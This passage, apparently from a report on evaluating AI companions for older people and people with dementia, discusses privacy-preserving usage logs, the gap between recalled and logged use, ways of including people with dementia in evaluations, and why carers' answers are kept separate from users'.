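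Usage logs can be intrusive, but measuring retention doesn't require transcripts. The supplier needs only the date each person last used the companion and can delete earlier dates. Even that date may reveal when someone was in hospital, so people should be able to refuse to share it without losing the companion, and answer questions by phone instead. Zhao and colleagues made sharing detailed usage data optional at their last follow-up, and about three-quarters of those who answered agreed. When asked to recall their use, the 14-day group reported using AI significantly less than the one-day group, but the shared data showed no significant difference.

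The county may want more than dates if it hopes to learn why conversations fail. Zubatiy and colleagues had to weigh that kind of information against privacy with their early Google speakers. They told participants not to reveal important personal details, because the information would go to Google. They now run Robin's language model on a secure university system so that people can speak more freely. Most councils couldn't do the same, but they could ask a few volunteers to share recordings and not collect anyone else's conversations.

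People with dementia may be unable to say whether a companion helps, or remember that they have one. The usual solution is to leave them out, as both New York's programme and the Tokyo trial did, so evaluators know least about some of the people a companion could most easily confuse or mislead. Many people with milder impairment can answer for themselves, as three of the women in the RoBoHoN series did. For others, a caseworker could ask one short question while the companion is in use and watch whether the person turns towards it, ignores it or becomes upset.

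Carers' answers are very useful, but they should be recorded separately from users' answers. In Zubatiy and colleagues' earlier studies, care partners described relief when a speaker took over some of their work. That relief is a real benefit and may improve life for both people. But a husband may also be relieved that the robot keeps his wife occupied while she finds it bewildering. If the county receives only his answer, it will record her as satisfied.
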